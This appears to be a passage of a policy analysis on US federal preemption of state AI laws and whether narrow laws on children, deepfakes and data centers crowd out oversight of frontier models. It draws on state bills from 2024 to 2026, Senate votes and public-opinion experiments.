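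Frontier models are also a national concern because a biological weapon or an escaped agent would not stay in the state where the developer trained the model. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, as supporting the FRONTIER Act because it sets "clear, uniform" standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Federal officials also have access to classified information, and under the bill they could issue emergency orders.

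Yet the savings clause fits the patchwork argument badly. It preserves state rules on children and chatbots, where Ambrose counts nearly 100 bills and small companies are most exposed. The July clause mainly removes three frontier laws, which apply to a few very large developers that can afford to comply. If Congress only wanted to reduce the number of conflicting rules, it would probably start with chatbots. The exemption makes more sense as a concession to the people who defeated the moratorium.

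Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Companies would have to accept the strictest rules in the country, but in return they would get a common standard that states would have less reason to add to.

### What child-safety groups did when they had an exemption

The groups refused the first offer in June 2025, perhaps only because they distrusted the wording about undue burdens. Their later behavior is better evidence of whether they would defend laws that protect other people.

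On December 12, 2025, more than 150 parents sent New York's governor a letter asking her to sign the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law about catastrophic risk, without weakening it. The Verge reported that two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, had organized the letter, and that some of the parents had lost children to harms they linked to chatbots or social media. Trump had signed his order the day before, promising to leave child safety laws alone. The parents supported the RAISE Act anyway, perhaps because it would regulate companies they had learned not to trust.

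The Tech Oversight Project also opposed Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Its director, Sacha Haworth, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft gave up state laws on children, civil rights and consumers, including ones not yet written, "for nothing in return". The draft would have left state laws on the use of AI in place, so many children's laws would probably have survived, but Haworth did not rely on that. Her objection could also mean that she might support a draft that offered something in return.

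Some conservatives have openly stated their terms for preempting state laws. The Daily Signal's opinion article *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) says that before Congress adopts field preemption, which would bar states from almost all regulation of the subject, it would first have to pass a far larger package, including KOSA's duty of care, parental consent for app downloads, age checks on pornography sites and the GUARD Act. Every item it names concerns children, so someone who accepted those terms could give up the state laws on frontier models without getting any federal duties on those models in return.

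Other groups spent the summer on children's legislation itself. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group, held a briefing against the KIDS Act on the day of the House vote, and Roll Call's account of the opposition is almost entirely about the bill's lack of a duty of care and about free speech. An organization can both oppose a weak children's bill and defend SB 53, but it has limited staff and can get only so many meetings with senators.

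The Alliance for Secure AI worries mainly about advanced systems, but its representative Brendan Steinhauser also attacked the June draft partly because states had done more on child safety. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would use it in court against state measures. Even with an exemption for child safety, state lawmakers would have a reason to resist preemption because they would lose authority over everything else.

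Even so, one of the letter's signers described a division of labor that resembles the July version of Section 9. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah. His position is consistent if he sees state law as a stopgap until Congress acts, but a senator looking for a compromise could quote his remarks to the panel in support of preemption.

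No child-safety group is known to have given up the state frontier laws in exchange for an exemption, and two of them defended such a law after Trump had offered an exemption. But they have not yet had to choose between a children's bill that was certain to pass and a frontier law in another state. Under Trahan's floor they would not have to make that choice, but the floor may not last. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. Republicans could ask for the July clause back in return for their votes, and offer KOSA to the groups most likely to object.

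## Whether narrow AI laws use up support for frontier oversight

If senators accepted preemption in exchange for passing KOSA, a children's law, supporters of frontier oversight would lose state statutes they have already won. Some of them also fear a slower loss through crowding out, in which passing or pursuing one measure makes another less likely. Legislators might spend their time and goodwill on age checks and watermarks and have little left for a bill on catastrophic risk. But a narrow law can also help a frontier bill by leaving behind allies, staff and legal wording that its sponsor can use.

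### How a narrow law could hurt or help a frontier bill

A narrow AI law can take up legislative time that frontier oversight needs. The Senate can spend most of a week on one contested bill, so a leader who schedules a vote on deepfakes may have no time left for a bill on safety plans. A narrow law can also make people feel that they have dealt with AI. A senator who voted for a chatbot bill can say so in a campaign ad, and few viewers will ask whether the bill covered model weights. Legislators can also knowingly give up a frontier measure in a bargain to get a narrow one. Once a narrow law is in force, the agency responsible for it may move its few AI specialists from frontier models to checking watermarks.

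But narrow campaigns can also bring in allies. Encode, a youth advocacy group, began in 2020 by opposing risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system. It later co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, the state's two main frontier bills. Legislators can learn on easier subjects. According to Broadband Breakfast, Doug Fiefia of Utah spent his first year on a law that lets people move their data between social media services, and then wrote a frontier bill, HB 286.

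A narrow law may create an office that a later law can use. A 2024 Utah law mainly required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, but it also set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and HB 286 would have sent reports of safety incidents to that office. Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act, which is separate from his Secure AI Development Act, could have a similar effect on NIST. Sen. Warner's office (2026) describes it as a bill against AI-made child sexual abuse material and intimate images, but it would also have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying AI models. Staff who had learned to test for one kind of output would be better prepared to test for others.

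Narrow laws can also set precedents. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 1119, a California law that requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The law will make it harder for developers that object to outside audits for catastrophic risk to argue that outside audits are unworkable in general.

### A simple test

Suppose that supporters of frontier oversight put some of their effort into a narrow bill. The change in the frontier law's chance of passing is

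change = −d + q·s

where d is the loss from the diverted effort, q is the narrow law's chance of passing, and s is the effect that the narrow law would later have on the frontier law's chances. The value of s is positive if the narrow law brings allies or a useful precedent, and negative if it leaves legislators feeling that they have done enough.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose d = 0.04 and q = 0.7. If s = 0.03, the change is −0.04 + 0.7 × 0.03 = −0.019, so the frontier law's chance of passing falls by about two percentage points. If s = 0.10, the change is −0.04 + 0.7 × 0.10 = +0.03, so the chance rises by three percentage points. The two effects cancel when s = d/q, or about 0.057.

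Supporters spend the effort whether or not the narrow bill passes, but in this formula they benefit only if it does. A bill with little chance of passing is therefore a poor use of effort for people who mainly care about frontier models, even if the law would help them a great deal. At q = 0.2, s would have to reach 0.20 for them to break even.

The formula is crude. A campaign can win allies even when its bill fails, and d may be close to zero if different people work on the two bills, as is often the case with parents' groups and AI safety groups. In a bargain, d hardly matters, and s is large and negative if the frontier law is given up to pass the narrow one.

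### What the experiments measured

There are no good estimates of d or s for AI laws. The closest evidence comes from experiments on public opinion, many of them about climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a carbon tax and a "nudge", a mild measure that steers people's choices without forcing them. The tax was $40 per ton, and the nudge would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

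In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer. Support fell to 55 percent when people could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In a second experiment, with 800 people, it fell by about eight points.

In an experiment with 802 people, adding the green energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, while adding a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44 percent. Support dropped only when the two policies addressed the same problem. The implications for AI depend on whether people see age checks for chatbots and safety plans for frontier models as answers to one problem. The press calls both "AI legislation", which probably encourages people to see them that way.

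The researchers also found the effect among 641 alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Of the alumni, 76 percent supported the carbon tax when they considered it before the nudge, and 59 percent when they considered the nudge first.

Information did reduce this effect. In the last experiment, 60 percent supported the tax after considering the nudge, but 72 percent did when the researchers had also told them how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge barely changed. Someone campaigning for a watermarking law could therefore say that it does nothing about dangerous models, probably without losing much support for the law.

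Other research has found less crowding out. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that focusing people on their own green behavior rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Their result does not contradict the earlier one, because personal actions such as turning down the heating at home aren't policies a government could adopt in place of a tax.

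The reverse worry is that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out that argument step by step and questions whether the talk causes the distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the argument in three experiments, published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the result does not show how institutions divide their funding, expertise and attention.

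None of these studies can establish what happens in a legislature. Hagmann and his colleagues measured support for hypothetical policies, and Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which is an even less direct measure of how legislators would vote. Survey respondents can worry about two harms at once, but a committee chair with one free hearing day has to choose which bill to hear. A more relevant experiment would ask legislative staff to divide a fixed number of hearing days among a list of AI bills, with a popular narrow bill included for only half the staff.

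### How many narrow laws there are

States have passed far more narrow AI laws than frontier laws, though trackers' totals differ. Curl and Rozenshtein cite more than 1,200 bills and almost 150 laws in 2025, using figures from the tracking company MultiState. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found about 210, of which around 20 became law.

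Counts of AI laws vary because the people who track them have to decide what qualifies. They might include all or none of the laws that create a study committee, limit a data center's water use or fund school software. The totals also depend on when they stop counting, since governors sign bills for weeks after legislatures finish. Counting by subject is even harder because one law may deal with both children and deepfakes.

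Curl and Rozenshtein report that, as of March 2026, nearly all states had laws against sexual deepfakes and more than half had laws on deceptive AI-made campaign media. Ambrose's count of chatbot safety bills can't be added to these because it covers proposals. For a rough comparison, the main frontier statutes are those of California, New York and Illinois.

Lau and colleagues give more detail on California, listing the groups of technology laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026.

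| Date announced | Subject | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors | 2 |
| September 10 | Children's safety online, including chatbots | 13 |
| September 21 | Energy and water use by data centers | 7 |
| September 30 | Other AI subjects, including automated discipline and firing | 13 |

Only the first two of these 35 laws clearly bear on oversight of frontier developers. A strict tracker would count far fewer laws, because it would leave out most of those on data centers and some of those on children.

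The larger number of narrow AI laws does not show that they crowd out frontier oversight. AI affects schools, employers, hospitals and elections in different ways, and each may need its own rules. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a single state's law can cover nearly all of them. Comparing passage rates would be more informative. By MultiState's count, about one in eight state AI bills became law in 2025. Two frontier bills became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so frontier bills passed at a below-average rate only if lawmakers introduced more than about 16 of them.

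### California from 2024 to 2026

Four state bills show how the duties on frontier developers have changed.

| Bill | Who it covers | Main duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Safety plan; outside audits; ability to shut the model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Published safety plan; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Signed in September 2025 |
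| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, on terms close to SB 53's | Published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; starts January 1, 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue of at least $500 million a year | Published safety plan; child protection plan for large chatbots; incident reports within 15 days | Died in the Utah Senate in 2026 |

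In 2024, narrow AI laws appeared to crowd out frontier oversight in California. Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes on September 17, then vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. The veto announcement mentioned that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, which made the veto somewhat easier to defend.

Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message. He argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the most expensive models and did not consider whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Signing the 17 other AI bills made the veto easier to defend, but the opposition might have led Newsom to veto SB 1047 anyway.

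Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener built these ideas into SB 53 and left out the audits and shutdown capability that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Two weeks later he signed the companion chatbot law, SB 243, and the age signal law, AB 1043. If the narrow laws had used up support for frontier oversight, SB 53 should have struggled to pass that year.

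Newsom vetoed a stricter children's bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed those two children's laws. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it might amount to a total ban for minors. He had also vetoed SB 7, the first workplace bill, before signing the milder SB 947 a year later. In each of these subjects he rejected broad duties and accepted lighter ones, so a bill's strictness predicts his decisions better than whether it dealt with frontier models.

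The 2026 laws on evaluators and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, could help make up for the outside audit requirement that Wiener removed from SB 53. If a later bill requires such audits, California will already have a system for deciding who is qualified to carry them out. Newsom signed both laws one day before he announced the 13 on children's safety.

### New York, Illinois and the value of a precedent

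New York also passed narrow and frontier laws in the same year. Its legislature approved rules for companion chatbots in the spring of 2025 and the RAISE Act in June. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after negotiating changes that moved it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. She had a ready-made text in SB 53, and companies could probably also use it to argue for weaker terms.

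Illinois followed with SB 315. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls it relatively strong and reports that Anthropic supported it. By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state measures like this one, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Obernolte and Trahan's draft took this approach.

These are the clearest examples of one AI law helping another, but in each case the template was a frontier law, so they do not show that a deepfake law would help in the same way. A legislator drafting duties on catastrophic risk can copy SB 53's definition of a large developer, but would find little to copy in a rule about campaign videos.

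### Utah's combined bill

Utah's HB 286 was a more direct attempt to use the popularity of child safety. It would have required a safety plan, plus a child protection plan if a large developer's chatbot had at least a million monthly users and children could foreseeably access it. It would also have given whistleblowers the right to sue. The bill passed a House committee without a dissenting vote.

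On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration helped stop it. The timing supports this, though the bill may also have failed for reasons that weren't recorded.

Trump had promised two months earlier to leave state child-safety laws alone, but the child protection plan in HB 286 did not stop the administration from opposing the safety plan. The White House objected to the whole bill, and the word "unfixable" suggests that it was not looking for amendments. The child protection plan may still have won votes in the House committee.

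Combining frontier duties with child protection in one bill may even have kept Utah from passing a children's law. A separate bill on chatbots and minors would have given the White House less reason to object, and Republican senators less reason to defer to the White House. A fair test would require a second Utah bill, introduced in the same session, with only the child protection plan.

Fiefia still won his Republican primary in June, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting state senator. The result doesn't show that voters wanted HB 286, since they choose candidates for many reasons, but it gives other Republican legislators some reason to think they could win a primary after a similar fight.

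### The two bills blocked in the US Senate

In September 2026, two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried first, on September 16. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and the company rather than the government would have decided when to use it.

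Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. Paul's proposed substitute was a study of the same danger rather than a law about a different one.

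Warner proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 29. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

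Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He was working on his own catastrophic risk bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Republican leader, John Thune, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill.

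Neither Paul nor Cruz is reported to have argued that existing laws on deepfakes or children made the bills unnecessary. On the day Cruz objected, House Speaker Mike Johnson answered calls for regulation by praising the companies' "statement of principles", which became the White House accord. If politicians felt that day that they had dealt with frontier risk, this voluntary promise on the same subject is a more likely reason than the narrow laws.

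Warner treated time as scarce. He told the Senate that he had cut the bill down as far as possible, and that if Congress did not get safety right, it might miss the chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security. His July package had covered many of these subjects together, but by September he had decided to put the frontier bill first.

### Where the Senate's time went

The best evidence for crowding out in Congress comes from the Senate's schedule. Just before senators left until after the November elections, Republican leaders used one of the last votes for the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill about data centers and electricity prices. It would have required state utility regulators to consider making large users pay for the grid upgrades they need. The House had passed it 417 to 3, but on September 30 it won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance,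 according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026).

Leaders could have used that vote for a frontier bill, but they had no bill that both parties supported. The data center bill's sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was also in a close race, and his opponent was attacking him over data centers. Thune scheduled the vote for electoral reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

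Democrats' rejection of the bill also counts against the idea that a weak measure satisfies people. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* quotes Chuck Schumer's complaint that "Not a single company has to comply with it." He and most Democrats rejected the bill because they wanted a mandatory one, and perhaps also to deny Husted a success before the election. Hagmann's participants, in contrast, became less willing to support the strong policy once a weak one was available.

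Senators complained about the crowded agenda. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work such as the budget and election security, but no narrow AI laws, and then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the session after them.

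Some of the shortage was deliberate. The House canceled nearly two weeks of votes in September because Republicans wanted to campaign. Warner's and Kennedy's requests also needed very little floor time. The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate could still pass bills that nobody strongly opposed, but his AI bill had a determined opponent.

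### Party control, lobbying and public alarm

Party control explains some of this record. Democrats governed all three states that passed frontier laws, while Republicans controlled Utah and both chambers of Congress. Party control also affects when the party out of power is willing to negotiate. In June, Semafor reported that many Democrats would rather wait until after the election, when they might have more influence over the final bill. But Democrats controlled California in both 2024 and 2025, so party control cannot explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law.

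Industry lobbying fits that change better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and most of its rivals fought that bill less hard than they had fought SB 1047. Companies also spent money to discourage other frontier bills. Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. But lobbyists don't always succeed. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, and he signed it.

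Public alarm can increase support for narrow and frontier laws at once. When a scandal or an accident puts AI in the news, legislators introduce bills about everything from chatbots to kill switches. Both kinds of bill multiplied in 2026, but this doesn't show that the narrow ones helped the frontier ones, because the Hugging Face break-in, later incidents and lawsuits over children's deaths could have produced both. Alarm was not enough to get a frontier law through Congress, which had passed none by the end of September even though the companies had disclosed more break-ins and some of their chief executives had called for slower development.

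Apart from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes platforms remove sexual deepfakes when victims report them, Congress has passed little law on AI harms of any kind. The Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled too. If narrow laws were using up the support for frontier oversight, Congress should be passing many of them. A common cause, such as party conflict or a long reluctance to regulate technology companies, explains the lack of both narrow laws and frontier oversight better than competition between the bills does.

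State legislatures also have more room for both kinds of bill. California's legislature handles hundreds of measures in the last weeks of a session, so d in the formula is probably small there. It is probably larger in the US Senate, where a contested bill can take days and needs 60 votes. Democrats will control the Senate calendar from January 2027. If they give a children's bill a week of floor time and then don't schedule the FRONTIER Act even though it has 60 votes, that would be the first strong federal evidence of crowding out.
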